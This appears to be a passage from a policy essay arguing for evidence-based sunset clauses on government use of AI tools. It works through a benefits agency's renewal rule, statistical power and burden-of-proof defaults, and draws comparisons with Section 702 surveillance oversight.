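The agency renews access if the 95% interval for the main outcome is entirely above zero, the best estimate is at least 3 points, and the estimate for wrongful refusals is within the limit. It ends access if the estimate for wrongful refusals exceeds that limit or if the entire interval for the main outcome is below 3 points. Any other result is inconclusive. The table applies this rule to three possible results.

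| Result | Change in main outcome, in percentage points | Extra wrongful refusals per 100 claims | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | 8 (3.8 to 12.2) | −0.5 (−2.2 to 1.2) | Renew, and let the other offices start |
| Clear harm | 5 (0.8 to 9.2) | 3 (1.0 to 5.0) | End access immediately |
| Inconclusive | 2 (−2.3 to 6.3) | 0.4 (−1.4 to 2.2) | Apply the remedy chosen in advance |

Managers would be most tempted to overrule the clear-harm result. If every office used the tool, about 5,000 more claims a year would get a correct decision on time, but about 3,000 more families would be wrongly refused. The agency decided before anyone had access that it would not accept this trade-off, and changing the limit in October would defeat its purpose.

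### Why the result may be inconclusive

With the inconclusive result, the tool could have twice the effect needed to justify its cost, or it could be making decisions worse. Such results are likely in a short programme. With a modest correlation of 0.02 between claims from the same office, the margin of error for the main outcome is about 4.3 points. If the tool's true effect were exactly the 3 points needed to justify its cost, the confidence interval would be entirely above zero only about 28% of the time.

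Even if reviewers re-checked every claim from those six months, the margin would shrink only to about 3.6 points, because the differences between offices would remain. A study would need about 250 offices to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain.

If the same 30 offices kept access for another six months while the others waited, and reviewers checked another 100 claims per office, the margin would narrow to about 3.9 points. This improvement is small, so an extension is most useful when appeals are still unresolved or staff are still learning. If the waiting offices got the tool, the comparison would end and the extra months would add little.

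**Enlarging the study** is usually more informative. If a neighbouring state added 60 similar offices, the margin would fall to about 3 points. This takes time and cooperation, and exposes more claimants to a tool that may not work.

The agency could also **narrow the access**, for instance by using the assistant for letters but not for eligibility decisions. This would reduce the risk of wrongful refusals, but the first study would provide little evidence about the narrower use. The agency should be especially wary of keeping the tool only for the staff group that did best, because that group may just have been lucky.

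Letting access lapse costs least in the short run. If the best estimate of 2 points is right, the tool would produce $400,000 of benefit a year and cost $600,000. But if its true effect were 6 points, ending access would give up a net benefit of $600,000 a year. One extension of up to a year, tied to a larger study, is therefore reasonable if harm has stayed within the set limit. After a second inconclusive result, access should lapse, because repeated temporary extensions could otherwise make it permanent.

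### Who has to prove what

The default matters most when the evidence is weak. An inconclusive result ends access if the default is to stop unless someone shows a gain, but lets it continue if the default is to keep going unless someone shows harm. The table gives the chance that access to a tool continues after a study of this size under each default, excluding the separate limit on wrongful refusals and any extension.

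| True effect on the main outcome | Survives if supporters must show a gain | Survives if critics must show harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | Almost 0% | 37% |
| No effect | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 points better | 28% | Almost 100% |
| 8 points better | 96% | Almost 100% |

Requiring proof of a gain to renew access would end many modestly useful tools, while requiring proof of harm to end access would keep almost every useless tool and more than a third of those that do serious damage. The choice of rule also affects how hard agencies try to find out whether a tool works. An agency that must show a gain has a reason to pay for a good study, whereas one that keeps its tool unless critics show harm benefits from a study too small to detect it.

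The agency should therefore usually bear the burden when a system affects people who can't refuse it, such as benefit claimants. But a full trial of a cheap spelling checker could cost more than any mistake the trial prevented.

### Objections to an evidence-based sunset

AI models change too quickly for a yearly review to keep up, and by October the supplier may have replaced the version that caseworkers used in the spring. Mushkani includes triggers for re-commissioning as well as sunset clauses, and the agency could do the same by testing every major update on old claims before staff use it. A supplier's claim that a new version has fixed the problems found in the study may justify a new trial with a new end date, but not renewal, because a supplier could otherwise escape every bad result by releasing an update.

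Agencies may also choose measures that are easy to meet. The published count of FBI searches for Americans under Section 702 fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. But in March 2026 the surveillance court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals and records. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the annual count could therefore have missed such searches. The fall may still be largely real, but the published figures aren't enough to establish its size.

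The same problem affects the FBI's reported compliance rate of 98.9%, because a search that nobody logged would not be counted. The law required the court's ruling to be published by 13 September, but two senators complained in late October that it was still secret. In the benefits example, the agency can't delay the findings because the analyst holds the data and publishes on a fixed date. People outside the agency, including claimants' representatives, should also help choose the main outcome before access begins.

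The most serious objection is that a lapse could remove a useful defence. If a security team relies on an AI system to detect intruders, ending the team's access during an attack would be reckless. The clause could allow one 60-day extension for this use, signed by a named official who sends the reasons to the legislature. The team should also practise working without the system. If it does so on randomly chosen days, comparing them with ordinary days will give some evidence of what the system adds.

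Section 702 allows a much longer transition. Collection can continue under its existing authorisation for about nine months after the lapse. After that, agencies will generally need individual court orders unless Congress acts. This protects intelligence gathering while lawmakers argue, but it also means that missing the deadline has few immediate consequences. A shorter transition would put more pressure on lawmakers to decide, but it would still need to give agencies enough time to switch safely to another method.
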